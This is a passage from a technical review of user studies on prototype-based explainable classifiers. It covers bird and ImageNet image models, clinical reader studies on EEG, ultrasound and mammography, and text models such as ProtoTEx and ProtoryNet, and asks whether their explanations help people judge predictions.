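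*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, with about 309 participants on average. Kim and colleagues had only 50 per study, and they also had to simplify the explanations. A full ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction contains ten prototypes with their source photographs, heat maps, scores and weights. After pilot tests, Kim and colleagues kept little more than the matched patches, but a session with ProtoPNet still took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 for GradCAM.

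### Accepting wrong predictions

In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction at a time with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was correct. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. For a group of this size, rejecting fewer than half of the wrong predictions is no better than guessing.

Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, repeated the task with a newer method, which adds prototypes to a finished classifier without changing its answers. An ordinary image network averages its grid of vectors into one vector $v$ and multiplies it by a table of weights $A$ to get the logits. EPIC inserts an invertible matrix $U$ and cancels it in the next step:

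$$Av=(AU^{-1})(Uv)$$

The logits are the same for any $U$, so $U$ can be trained to make each number in the vectors respond to one visual pattern. For each number $k$, the method finds the location where that number is highest and takes the vector $p$ there. Training raises $p_k/\|p\|$, which is 1 when no other number is active at that location. The five training images that activate number $k$ most strongly serve as its prototypes.

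Sixty people per dataset answered 20 questions each. They rejected 44.7% of the wrong predictions on ImageNet and 29.4% on the birds. The table shows the percentages of bird predictions that people accepted. It includes InfoDisent, a 2024 prototype model that also keeps a pretrained backbone.

| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 5.2 |
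| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 3.2 |
| InfoDisent | 80.7 | 57.3 | 23.4 |
| EPIC | 61.1 | 70.6 | −9.5 |

A difference of zero would mean that people accepted correct and wrong predictions equally often. ProtoPNet did better than GradCAM on this measure, while people who saw EPIC's explanations accepted wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Different people judged different methods, so only the large gaps in the table are informative.

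Even the difference for ProtoPNet is too small to be of much use. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 birds correctly and a user accepts its predictions at the ProtoPNet rates. The user accepts 586 correct answers and 107 wrong ones, so the accepted answers are about 85% accurate, compared with 80% for all the model's answers. But the user also rejects 214 correct answers to avoid 93 wrong ones.

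Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for a conclusion that has already been proposed. ProtoPNet may add to the problem because its explanations display the closest matches for the class it has chosen. When a prediction was wrong, participants in this task saw the best available evidence for the wrong species and none for any other. But the experiment can't show that the explanations caused the acceptance, because no group judged predictions without them. Kim and colleagues left that group out because a photograph with neither a species name nor an explanation would have given people nothing to judge. Some participants may have accepted errors because they assumed that the model was usually right.

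### Choosing among four explanations

In the distinction task, participants saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On birds that the models had classified correctly, participants scored 71.2% with GradCAM, 54.5% with ProtoPNet, 45.6% with BagNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

GradCAM lost its lead on photographs that its network had misclassified, where participants picked the correct species only 26.4% of the time. When Kim and colleagues instead asked which species the network had predicted, participants were right for 53.6% of misclassified photographs. The heat maps apparently showed the network's prediction whether or not it was correct. A faithful explanation should do that, but it doesn't help anyone notice a mistake. Kim and colleagues did not run the distinction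 task on misclassified photographs for either prototype model, so the 54.5% for ProtoPNet reflects only correct predictions.

ProtoTree's low score comes from an altered task. The trained tree's 511 branching points and decisions of up to ten steps overwhelmed the pilot participants. So in the main study, people saw the model's path up to the last two steps and decided for themselves whether each of the two remaining prototypes appeared in the photograph. Their two answers led to one of four species.

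Participants answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example tree correctly, so unfamiliarity with decision trees doesn't explain the result. Kim and colleagues also tried a version of the agreement task in which people looked for the first step they disagreed with. Their verdicts on the predictions were correct 52.8% of the time, which is again no better than guessing. People could not reliably tell whether a photograph contained a given prototype.

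### Whether the matches look similar

Hoffmann and colleagues used altered photographs to show that ProtoPNet's similarity scores can differ from human judgments. Kim and colleagues later measured this difference on ordinary photographs by asking participants to rate each match. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the model's scores was 0.06, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

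The ProtoPNet result is less clear. The rank correlations were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, and neither was statistically significant (p = 0.49 and p = 0.12). These figures are consistent with a sample of about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation in either direction.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticised the design of HIVE and ran a larger study. They argue that ratings on a fine scale are unreliable when people disagree about what each level means. They also point out that ProtoPNet's rectangles can include parts of the bird that the heat map leaves out. Finally, they object that HIVE sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, although the model uses them to decide.

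Davoodi and colleagues tested six part-prototype models on birds, cars and a seven-class set of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. These included Deformable ProtoPNet, which lets the pieces of a prototype shift, and SPARROW, which adds penalties meant to keep prototypes distinct and narrow. The researchers outlined the area where the heat map exceeded 70% instead of drawing boxes. They showed participants two items at a time and let them choose one, both or neither, rather than collecting ratings. Participants again came from Mechanical Turk, but they first had to pass a qualifying test without a mistake.

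The table shows, in percent, how often people accepted a prototype as a good patch, how often they judged a prototype and its match in a new photograph to be similar, and how often they correctly predicted the model's decision. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the last test because its decision tree did not fit the format.

| Model | Good prototype | Similar match | Decision predicted |
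|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

TesNet's 95.2% came from an easy question. The instructions asked people to imagine someone pointing at the patch and saying that the picture shows a bird because of this part. A sharp picture of a wing passes, although every species in the dataset has wings. The result shows that TesNet's patches contain recognisable parts, but not that a person could use them to tell species apart.

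The similarity results are more damaging. For every model, people judged fewer than half of the matches similar. Davoodi and colleagues picked the prototypes that mattered most to the decision on each photograph, so prototypes with little influence can't account for the low figures. Of the five models that came after ProtoPNet, only TesNet scored higher. The question may have been strict. Even ACE, a method that groups similar patches without classifying anything, scored only 30.6% when people compared two patches from the same group.

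An observation made while preparing the study suggests why good classifiers produce poor matches. With just one prototype per class, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven classes of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves, but the matches looked very unlike the prototypes. Such a model classifies a photograph correctly if the photograph is closer to the prototype of its own class than to those of the other six, even if a person would see no resemblance. Davoodi and colleagues conclude that using few prototypes makes an explanation shorter but can make the matches worse.

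### Predicting the model's answer

The 96.0% for ProtoPNet in the last column seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, whose participants picked the right explanation 54.5% of the time, but people had different information in the two tests. The right answer in both was the class that the model had chosen, because Kim and colleagues used only correctly classified photographs for ProtoPNet.

Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten most strongly activated prototypes in order, each with its match in the photograph. They labeled each prototype with its class number and a confidence figure relative to the top match. Participants then guessed the number of the class the model had predicted. Their instructions said that the model decides by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. If seven of the ten prototypes are labeled 41, a participant can answer "41" without looking at the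 birds.

So the task may come down to counting labels. A version with the photographs blanked out would have measured how much the pictures contribute, but the study did not include one. This reading would explain why people can follow ProtoPNet's final addition when they have the class numbers and scores, but do much worse when they have to judge from the patches alone which species matches best. Davoodi and colleagues' finding that people judged only 40.4% of ProtoPNet's matches similar supports this reading.

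They also kept only the photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes alone led to the same decision as the full model. This is reasonable when testing whether people understand an explanation, since nobody can predict a decision from evidence that does not determine it, but it excludes the cases in which a short explanation fails. Only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on the bird photographs passed this filter, and even 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced only 39% of its decisions.

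ProtoPool also did badly on the remaining decisions, of which participants predicted 48.8% across the three datasets. If that rate held for the birds, ten prototypes would both determine the decision and let a person predict it in about 6% of cases. ProtoPool's species share prototypes, which keeps the model's list of prototypes short but makes the explanation of a single decision harder to use. Because of this sharing, participants saw three class numbers beside each prototype and had up to thirty labels to weigh.

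Tests without class numbers give far lower scores. In the second EPIC study, Borycki and colleagues showed people a photograph with explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and asked which of the two the model had chosen. Guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 56.8% on ImageNet and 55.0% on the birds. Borycki and colleagues list these figures for other models on the birds:

| Model | Correct choices (%) |
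|---|---|
| LucidPPN | 67.9 |
| InfoDisent | 64.7 |
| ProtoConcepts | 62.1 |
| PIP-Net | 60.0 |
| EPIC | 55.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 51.5 |

Only ProtoPNet's score is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When the alternative was the runner-up, its explanations let people predict its choice 96% of the time with class numbers and about half the time without them. LucidPPN and ProtoConcepts, which both show more about each match than ProtoPNet does, scored well above it. The extra information may help, although the figures don't come from a single experiment with the same people. The best score, 67.9%, is still modest. If participants knew the answer in some cases and guessed in the rest, they would have known it 36% of the time.

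Scores depend as much on the choice of alternatives as on the model. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports 73% on ImageNet for a method that draws its prototypes with an image generator instead of taking them from a dataset, and compares this with 57% for EPIC. In the ProDG test, however, one explanation came from strongly activated classes and the other from randomly selected ones. Telling a tortoise from a random object is much easier than telling it from the runner-up class, so the comparison doesn't show that ProDG explains better.

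### Naming a class and locating a part

A person can also recognise a class from its prototypes without being able to follow any particular decision. Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) tested this with a game of "Guess who?" in *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*. Fifteen people saw the prototypes for a class and had to name it from a list of ten. The classes were everyday ones from ImageNet, so no expert knowledge was needed. Participants were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet and 55% with ProtoTree.

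ProtoPNet's prototypes for a snowmobile include views of the whole vehicle, which anyone can name. ProtoTree shows the prototypes along a path through the tree, and many of those near the top are unrelated to the final class. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues note that the path for the snowmobile looks almost like one for an aeroplane until the last prototype, which contains snow.

Yet the participants judged only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. A few clear pictures were enough to win the game, and the others added little. Knowing a class's prototypes also doesn't tell anyone which ones the network will match. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues rotated a photograph of a western grebe by 25 degrees, one of the three closest prototypes showed background from another class.

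In their 2026 study of DisParQ, Pardyl and colleagues tested the more specific ability to match a prototype to a region of a new image. Participants saw the patches that illustrate one prototype and a new image in which the model had marked four regions. They picked the region that matched the prototype, or "none of the above", and the correct answer was the region where the model had located the prototype. Each of the 120 participants answered 21 questions, seven for each of three methods, without knowing which method each question used. The third method, CFM, finds its concepts with a backbone trained on images and text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give at most 25%.

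| Method | All | Birds | Cars | PartImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69.1 | 65.0 | 72.9 | 69.3 |
| PIP-Net | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| CFM | 51.5 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 48.6 |

This is better evidence than the test with class numbers, because people had to use the pictures. It is also the most careful comparison of the three methods, with the same participants and images for each. The prototypes were among the four most important for a prediction, so they were relevant to what the model did. DisParQ's lead over PIP-Net was statistically significant overall, on the cars, and on PartImageNet, but not on the birds.

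The task covers only one step of the model, though. Someone who finds the right wheel has predicted where the model will locate a concept, but not which class it will choose, which also depends on the decoder. Pardyl and colleagues did not test whether participants could spot wrong predictions.

### Preferring an explanation

People like having explanations even when they can't use them well. Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over the one they had just seen. On average, they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 for automatic grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. Recent prototype models lose far less accuracy than that, so these participants would accept the loss.

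It is unclear whether people should accept this loss of accuracy. A model that is 10.9 points less accurate makes 109 more errors in every 1,000 decisions, and its users would have to catch at least that many to make up the difference. At the acceptance rates for ProtoPNet, they would catch fewer than half of all errors and reject many correct answers. The preference was also hypothetical, since nobody in the study faced the consequences of their choice.

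Participants' views of their own understanding were not a good guide either. On a scale where 3 meant fair and 4 meant good, they rated it 3.7 after reading how the method worked and 3.8 after the task. The rating fell to 3.5 after they learned their scores. Several wrote that they had done worse than they expected, and none wrote that they had done better.

Some newer papers still measure little beyond people's opinions of the images. *Tell me why* (2025) builds a prototype classifier on a large pretrained vision model, but in its user study people judged only whether a prototype's images showed the same thing. The paper acknowledges that showing the method is useful in a clinic would require a more complex study, with protocols like HIVE. Expense is a weak reason to omit a basic test of this kind, since the GradCAM distinction study cost $70 for 50 participants, though designing such a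 study also takes time and expertise.

Borycki and colleagues asked people to rank ProDG, InfoDisent and EPIC by how well their prototypes reflected the model's decision. ProDG came first with an average rank of 1.85, against 1.95 and 2.20. A generator can draw clean, complete objects, which may appeal more than a crop from a cluttered photograph. But none of its pictures is in the training data, so an auditor could not use them to trace a decision back to a record.

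Pardyl and colleagues collected ratings and test scores from the same people, and the ratings did not track the scores. On the birds, participants rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than PIP-Net's on a 1-to-5 scale, but located the matching region about equally well with both. On PartImageNet, they rated all three methods similarly low but found the right region 16 percentage points more often with DisParQ than with PIP-Net.

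## Clinicians working with a prototype model

Most lay people in the bird studies could not tell from the matched patches when a prediction was wrong. Clinicians know the task, so they may learn more from these comparisons. A neurologist might see that two brain recordings differ in an important way even though the model scores them as similar. But a clinician who sees a prototype usually sees the model's answer too, and an accurate answer helps even without an explanation. To show that prototypes help, a study has to separate their effect from the effect of the answer.

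### Brain recordings with a similar case beside them

*Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests a prototype model on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Intensive care units use EEG to detect seizures, because every further hour of seizures raises the risk of permanent disability or death. The model, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts 50-second recordings into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and everything else. There are no sharp boundaries between these patterns, and pairs of the 124 people who labelled the data agreed only 52% of the time on average. The researchers treated the majority vote as the correct label.

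The preprint, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), describes the model in detail. The backbone turns each ten-second piece of a recording $x$ into 255 numbers and joins the five pieces into one vector $f(x)$. Each prototype $p_j$ represents a whole recording rather than a part of one, and its similarity to the new recording depends on the angle between the two vectors:

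$$s_j = 64\,\frac{f(x)\cdot p_j}{\|f(x)\|\,\|p_j\|}$$

The model has 45 prototypes, five for each class and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes. The paired prototypes represent recordings that fall between two patterns. Projection ties every prototype to a real recording that at least 20 experts labelled, so a clinician can see the recording and the experts' votes.

The full interface shows the three closest prototypes, with the similarity, weight and points for each. In the published example, the closest recording has a similarity of 0.911 and adds 0.392 points, while the third closest has a similarity of only 0.760 but adds 0.417. A clinician who went by similarity alone would misjudge which recording counted most. The interface also doesn't show why two recordings are similar. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the clinician has to infer how much the model relied on features such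 as the height of the waves or the distance between peaks.

ProtoPMed-EEG had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for SPaRCNet, the black box that supplied its starting weights. In a Duke University press release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), Rudin, a co-author, cited this as an example of an interpretable model outperforming a black box. However, SPaRCNet was designed for ten-second recordings and ProtoPMed-EEG uses an extra 40 seconds, so the gain could come from the longer recordings rather than from the prototypes.

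Eight of the 13 medical professionals the researchers invited completed the reader study. They included a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several fields, but none of the doctors had completed specialist training in reading EEGs. Each classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with help and once without. The help was simpler than the full interface. It showed one prototype recording beside the new one, and a bar chart of the model's probabilities for the six classes.

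Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. Every reader improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points, and the share of seizures they recognised rose from 45% to 65%. Little of this improvement came from practice, since the three readers who had help in the first session gained 20 points on average, compared with 27 for the five who had it in the second, according to the individual results in the preprint.

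The study can't show how much the prototypes contributed, because no condition showed the bar chart alone. A reader who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar would have matched the model's accuracy, which the article does not give for these 100 recordings. Some readers' comments suggest that the chart mattered. One found it "useful to have the probabilities", and another thought the AI was weakest at finding a comparable EEG. The press release says the readers did better than people who had used a similar black box in a previous study, but that comparison can't replace a control group in the same experiment.

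The result is also limited because Barnett and colleagues selected recordings on which the experts largely agreed. This makes the right answers more reliable, but it leaves out many of the ambiguous recordings that clinicians would most want help with and that the paired prototypes were designed for.

### Adding explanations to predictions

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart, but here they had to judge by eye, which they are not trained to do. Each participant assessed 65 images three times, at least 24 hours apart: first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation.

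The model was a modified ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet is a classifier, so the researchers divided pregnancy from week 13 to week 42 into 13 ranges, most about two weeks wide. They let each prototype count towards several ranges, because fetuses of similar ages share features. They also removed small weights, so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. The explanations used boxes and heat maps to pair regions of the new image with regions of training images.

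| Condition | Average error (days) | Estimates within the model's range (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 | 35 |
| With the model's estimate | 15.7 | 70 |
| With the estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73 |
| Model alone | 9.4 | – |

The estimates reduced the average error by 7.8 days, and the explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Based on the ten individual changes, the 95% confidence interval for the explanations' effect runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. The explanations may have had a useful effect that the study was too small to detect. But everyone saw the explanations last, so practice could account for some or all of the 1.4 days. Even with both kinds of help, the clinicians' average error was about 1.5 times the model's.

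Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by how far a clinician moved towards the model. If $a_1$ is the clinician's unaided estimate, $a_2$ the later estimate and $m$ the model's estimate, the weight of advice is

$$w=\frac{a_1-a_2}{a_1-m}$$

A value of 0 means the clinician ignored the model, and 1 means the clinician adopted its estimate. The average was 0.65 with estimates alone and 0.71 with explanations, again not a significant difference.

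Individual results varied widely around these averages. Six clinicians did better with explanations and four did worse. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Two others agreed with the model on every image, with or without explanations.

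The model was much more accurate than the clinicians, so a clinician persuaded by the explanations to follow it would usually improve, even without understanding the comparison. A better test is whether explanations help clinicians choose when to follow the model. Nicolson and colleagues called reliance appropriate if a clinician moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own unaided one, or did not move towards it when it was worse. By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, which is not a significant difference either.

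One clinician improved without deferring much more to the model. Their error fell by 7.1 days, while their agreement with the model rose only from 29% to 37%. The clinician wrote that the algorithm indicated where to look, although it was sometimes "completely off". The explanations may have taught the clinician something about the images, but with only one case, practice is an equally plausible reason for the improvement.

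The explanations did not increase trust. Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Over the whole study, the clinicians' average comfort with using such algorithms in their own practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but they gave that opinion only after using them, so a hospital could not have used it to choose suitable users in advance.

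### Explanations that make experts worse

Four clinicians were less accurate with prototypes, two by more than four days and two by about a day or less. Other reader studies from 2025 and 2026 also found that explanations can reduce the benefit of a prediction or make a wrong one more convincing, although they tested different kinds of explanation.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, randomly assigned 153 primary care physicians to one of four kinds of help with diagnosing skin conditions. One group saw only the model's prediction and its confidence. Each of the other three groups also saw one addition: a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text written by a language model. The similar images closely resemble a prototype explanation, but they are post-hoc.

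Without help, the physicians' first answer was right for 11.5% of images. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, the largest of the four gains, and the prediction with a text raised it by 17.7. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant, so it is only weak evidence that the texts made the prediction less helpful. The study also found no evidence that similar images helped physicians more than the prediction alone.

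In MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu concludes that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". Wrong predictions barely lowered the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to expertise, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The comparison with medical students is better evidence that expertise mattered, because the students did the same task and followed the model more readily.

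Specialists can be misled too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heat maps. When the AI was wrong, the heat maps made its advice more persuasive. A matching case could have the same effect. The EEG study does not report how readers did when ProtoPMed-EEG was wrong, so it can't show whether this happens.

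Explanations do sometimes help experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports better diagnoses with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. This is consistent with the complaints in the ultrasound study, where one participant wrote that the boxes and heat maps were often unrelated to the test image. Clinicians may benefit more from explanations that use the features they already look for.

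### Training prototypes with a radiologist's markings

One way to get such explanations is to have an expert mark the relevant regions before training. *IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) used this approach for mammograms after a plain ProtoPNet had reached high accuracy by using medically irrelevant parts of the image. The model first classifies the edge of a breast mass as sharply defined, indistinct or spiculated (with spikes radiating from it). It then uses the three scores to estimate whether the mass is malignant.

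A radiologist marked the informative parts of the edge on 30 images. For the other training images, the researchers had only a rectangle around the mass. The mask $m_i$ is 0 inside the marked region of image $i$ and 1 outside it. If $g_j(x_i)$ is the similarity map of prototype $j$ and $U$ stretches the map to the size of the image, the added training cost is

$$\sum_i\left(\sum_{j\in\text{same class}}\|m_i\odot U(g_j(x_i))\|_2+\sum_{j\in\text{other classes}}\|g_j(x_i)\|_2\right)$$

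The first part penalises a prototype of the right class for responding outside the marked region. The second penalises prototypes of other classes for responding anywhere. Unlike the corrections in the skin-lesion study, these penalties steer the prototypes during training, and the expert does not need to know what the shortcut is.

To check the effect, the researchers took the 5% of pixels where each prototype responded most strongly. With the plain ProtoPNet, 51% of these pixels lay on the mass, compared with 94% for IAIA-BL. The share on the exact parts of the edge that the radiologist had marked rose from 24% to 41%, so most of the strongest response still fell elsewhere. The markings may not explain all of the improvement, because IAIA-BL also averages the nine best-matching grid cells instead of using only the best one.

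The test also uses the same stretched maps that the training loss penalises. Because a score can depend on pixels outside the highlighted area, training could move the highlight onto the mass while the network still used some of the surrounding tissue. A more direct test would alter the tissue around the mass and measure the change in the prototype scores.

The markings did not reduce accuracy. On 78 test images, the area under the ROC curve for the type of edge was 0.95 for both IAIA-BL and a plain VGG-16, and 0.91 for ProtoPNet. The final step is also easy to check:

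$$y^{\text{malignant}}=-16\,y^{\text{sharp}}-10\,y^{\text{indistinct}}+6\,y^{\text{spiculated}}$$

A spiculated edge raises the malignancy score and the other two edge types lower it, as a radiologist would expect. IAIA-BL scored 0.84 for malignancy on 75 masses, VGG-16 scored 0.87, and radiologists who had more information than the models scored 0.91. With so few masses, these differences are uncertain, but a radiologist has little reason to defer to this model. Its prediction would also rarely change what happens next, because doctors recommend a biopsy for any mass with more than a 2% chance of being malignant. Any benefit would come largely from the explanation, but Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues left reader studies to future work.

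### From reader studies to routine care

All the readers in these studies worked on stored images or recordings, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. The physicians in the dermatology study had no patient history and could not examine the patients. Most of the sonographers scan patients daily, but they saw the explanations in only one stage of the study. With several months of use, they might learn when a comparison is useful, or might stop looking at the prototypes.

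The mix of cases also differs from that on a ward. The EEG study used equal numbers of all six classes, but 60% of the recordings that Barnett and colleagues collected from a second hospital belonged to the "other" class. With the model's help, readers still mistook 18% of "other" recordings for a seizure or a seizure-like pattern. At that rate, 1,000 recordings from the second hospital would produce about 108 false alarms. Without the model there would be about 258, so it could still save a lot of unnecessary work.

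A trial in routine care could randomly assign clinicians to see either predictions alone or predictions with prototypes. It would need many more than ten clinicians because individuals respond so differently. It would also need enough wrong predictions to show whether the prototypes help clinicians reject them.

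## Text classifiers that explain by example

A text has no parts as obvious as a bird's wing in a photograph, so a prototype could stand for a phrase, a sentence or a whole document. A phrase alone lacks the context that settles its meaning. A whole restaurant review may praise the food, complain about the waiter and conclude that the meal wasn't worth the money. Hong, Baek and Wang (2020) point out in *Interpretable Text Classification Via Prototype Trajectory* that a reader struggles to see why such a review counts as similar to another that also covers several things.

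Elhadri and colleagues cite one definition from linguistics, in which a prototypical sentence is an affirmative statement in the active voice and the indicative mood. But one of the clearest prototypes that Hong and colleagues' model learned from restaurant reviews is "I won't be going back", which is not affirmative.

Prototypes are also harder to display for text than for images. A developer can show an image prototype as a patch cut from a photograph, but a text prototype is a vector, which nobody can read directly. Developers usually print the training texts nearest to the vector and let the reader work out what those texts have in common.

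### ProtoTEx: detecting propaganda

In *PROTOTEX*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2022) adapted Li's digit network to decide whether a sentence from a news article contains propaganda, such as name-calling or exaggeration. Their dataset has 21,230 sentences, of which 35.2% contain propaganda. BART-large, a pretrained language model, turns each sentence into an array of numbers. ProtoTEx has 20 prototypes in the same format, called prototype tensors. It measures the squared distance from the sentence to every prototype, rescales the distances and multiplies them by a table of weights to get the two logits.

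The training objective keeps Li's terms $R_1$ and $R_2$, which pull prototypes towards training examples and training examples towards prototypes. Das and colleagues dropped the term for rebuilding the input because it made training unstable. ProtoTEx therefore can't turn a prototype back into text, and it has no projection step, so the training sentences in an explanation only illustrate the prototypes.

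Sentences without propaganda are also hard to represent with prototypes, because all they share is the absence of certain features. Das and colleagues gave this class a single negative prototype and the propaganda class the other 19. Training alternates between two stages, one of which moves the prototypes towards sentences of their own class. The other adjusts BART and the weights, and pulls sentences towards the nearest prototype of their own class, so that sentences without propaganda form a separate cluster.

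ProtoTEx reached an F1 score of 0.75, averaged over the two classes, the same as plain BART-large. BERT-large, another pretrained language model, scored 0.73, and a nearest-neighbour classifier using BART's vectors scored 0.67. A simpler version of ProtoTEx, without the negative prototype or the alternating stages, scored 0.62, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

Rescaling the distances raised the full model's score from 0.69 to 0.75 and prevented a form of prototype collapse. Das and colleagues listed the five training sentences nearest to each of the 20 prototypes. The 100 entries included 88 different sentences with rescaling but only 17 without it, so without rescaling, nearly every explanation would have shown the same few examples.

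### What readers did with the examples

Das and colleagues collected 540 responses from Mechanical Turk workers about 20 test sentences. ProtoTEx had misclassified half of these sentences, and the researchers told the workers to expect this. Each explanation consisted of five training sentences, one for each of the prototypes that most influenced the prediction.

In the first task, participants judged whether a sentence contained propaganda. They were right 59% of the time without help and 44% when shown five random training sentences, so irrelevant examples can make people less accurate. Das and colleagues then resampled the responses to simulate models of different accuracy. Participants who saw both the prediction and the examples were right 84% of the time if the model was always right, 67% if it was right three-quarters of the time, and 26% if it was always wrong.

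ProtoTEx's F1 scores imply that it classifies about 79% of the full test set correctly, so of these figures, 67% is closest to what a user could expect. That is better than people did alone but worse than the model would do alone. As in the EEG study, no group saw the predictions without the examples, so the benefit may have come from the predictions rather than the examples.

The second task measured simulatability. Participants predicted the model's decision correctly 50% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 43.3% of the time with random ones. Chance was 40%, because two of the five possible answers meant propaganda, two meant no propaganda and one meant "no idea". Participants chose "no idea" 8% of the time with ProtoTEx's examples and 23.3% of the time with random ones. Among the remaining answers, 54% were right with ProtoTEx's examples and 56% with random ones. ProtoTEx's examples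 made people more willing to predict but no more accurate when they did, which casts doubt on Das and colleagues' conclusion that the examples help people to simulate the model.

Participants also predicted the model's answers more accurately when it was right (57%) than when it was wrong (43%). The same pattern could arise if they ignored the examples and assumed that the model agreed with them. People who judge 59% of sentences correctly would then predict the model's answer correctly about 59% of the time when it is right and 41% when it is wrong.

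Only one of the 20 prototypes, the negative prototype, represents ordinary sentences, which may have made the task harder. At least four of the five examples therefore represented propaganda prototypes, whatever the model predicted.

### From whole texts to clauses

*Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (2019) introduced ProSeNet, a model in which each prototype represents a whole sequence. A recurrent network, which reads its input in order and keeps a running summary, turns the text into one vector. ProSeNet compares this vector with its prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The paper reports that user feedback improved the prototypes without reducing accuracy. According to Hong and colleagues, ProSeNet was tested only on texts of fewer than 25 words and needs hundreds of prototypes. When they compared models on IMDB film reviews, ProSeNet classified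 86.3% correctly, against 93.1% for DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

Hong and colleagues' own model, ProtoryNet, matches each sentence to a prototype sentence. If $e_t$ is the vector of sentence $t$ and $p_k$ a prototype, their similarity is

$$s_{t,k}=\exp\left(-\frac{\|e_t-p_k\|}{10}\right)$$

For each sentence, ProtoryNet keeps only the similarity to the closest prototype and sets the others to zero. A recurrent network then processes the resulting sequence and classifies the review. With further training of its sentence encoder, ProtoryNet scored 91.4% on IMDB and came within 1.9 points of DistilBERT on average across six datasets. On Amazon reviews, 14 prototypes, few enough for a person to read in a minute, gave the same accuracy as the initial 200.

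The sequence of matches doesn't show how the recurrent network combines them, and that step affects the answer. Hong and colleagues gave each prototype a sentiment score and tried simpler ways of combining the scores. On IMDB, averaging them gave 60.2% accuracy, and logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, gave 85.9%. Some of the loss in accuracy compared with the recurrent network may come from replacing the prototypes with single numbers and, for logistic regression, from cutting reviews to ten sentences.

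Some individual matches are misleading too. ProtoryNet matched "Yes, it's pricey but well worth it" to a prototype with a sentiment score of 0.028 out of 1, about refusing to spend that kind of money without good service. Both sentences are about price, but they reach opposite conclusions. To test whether people could spot such faults, Hong and colleagues showed them three wrong predictions and asked which prototype was badly matched. Technically trained participants did better with ProtoryNet than with ProSeNet. Among the other participants, the difference was not significant.

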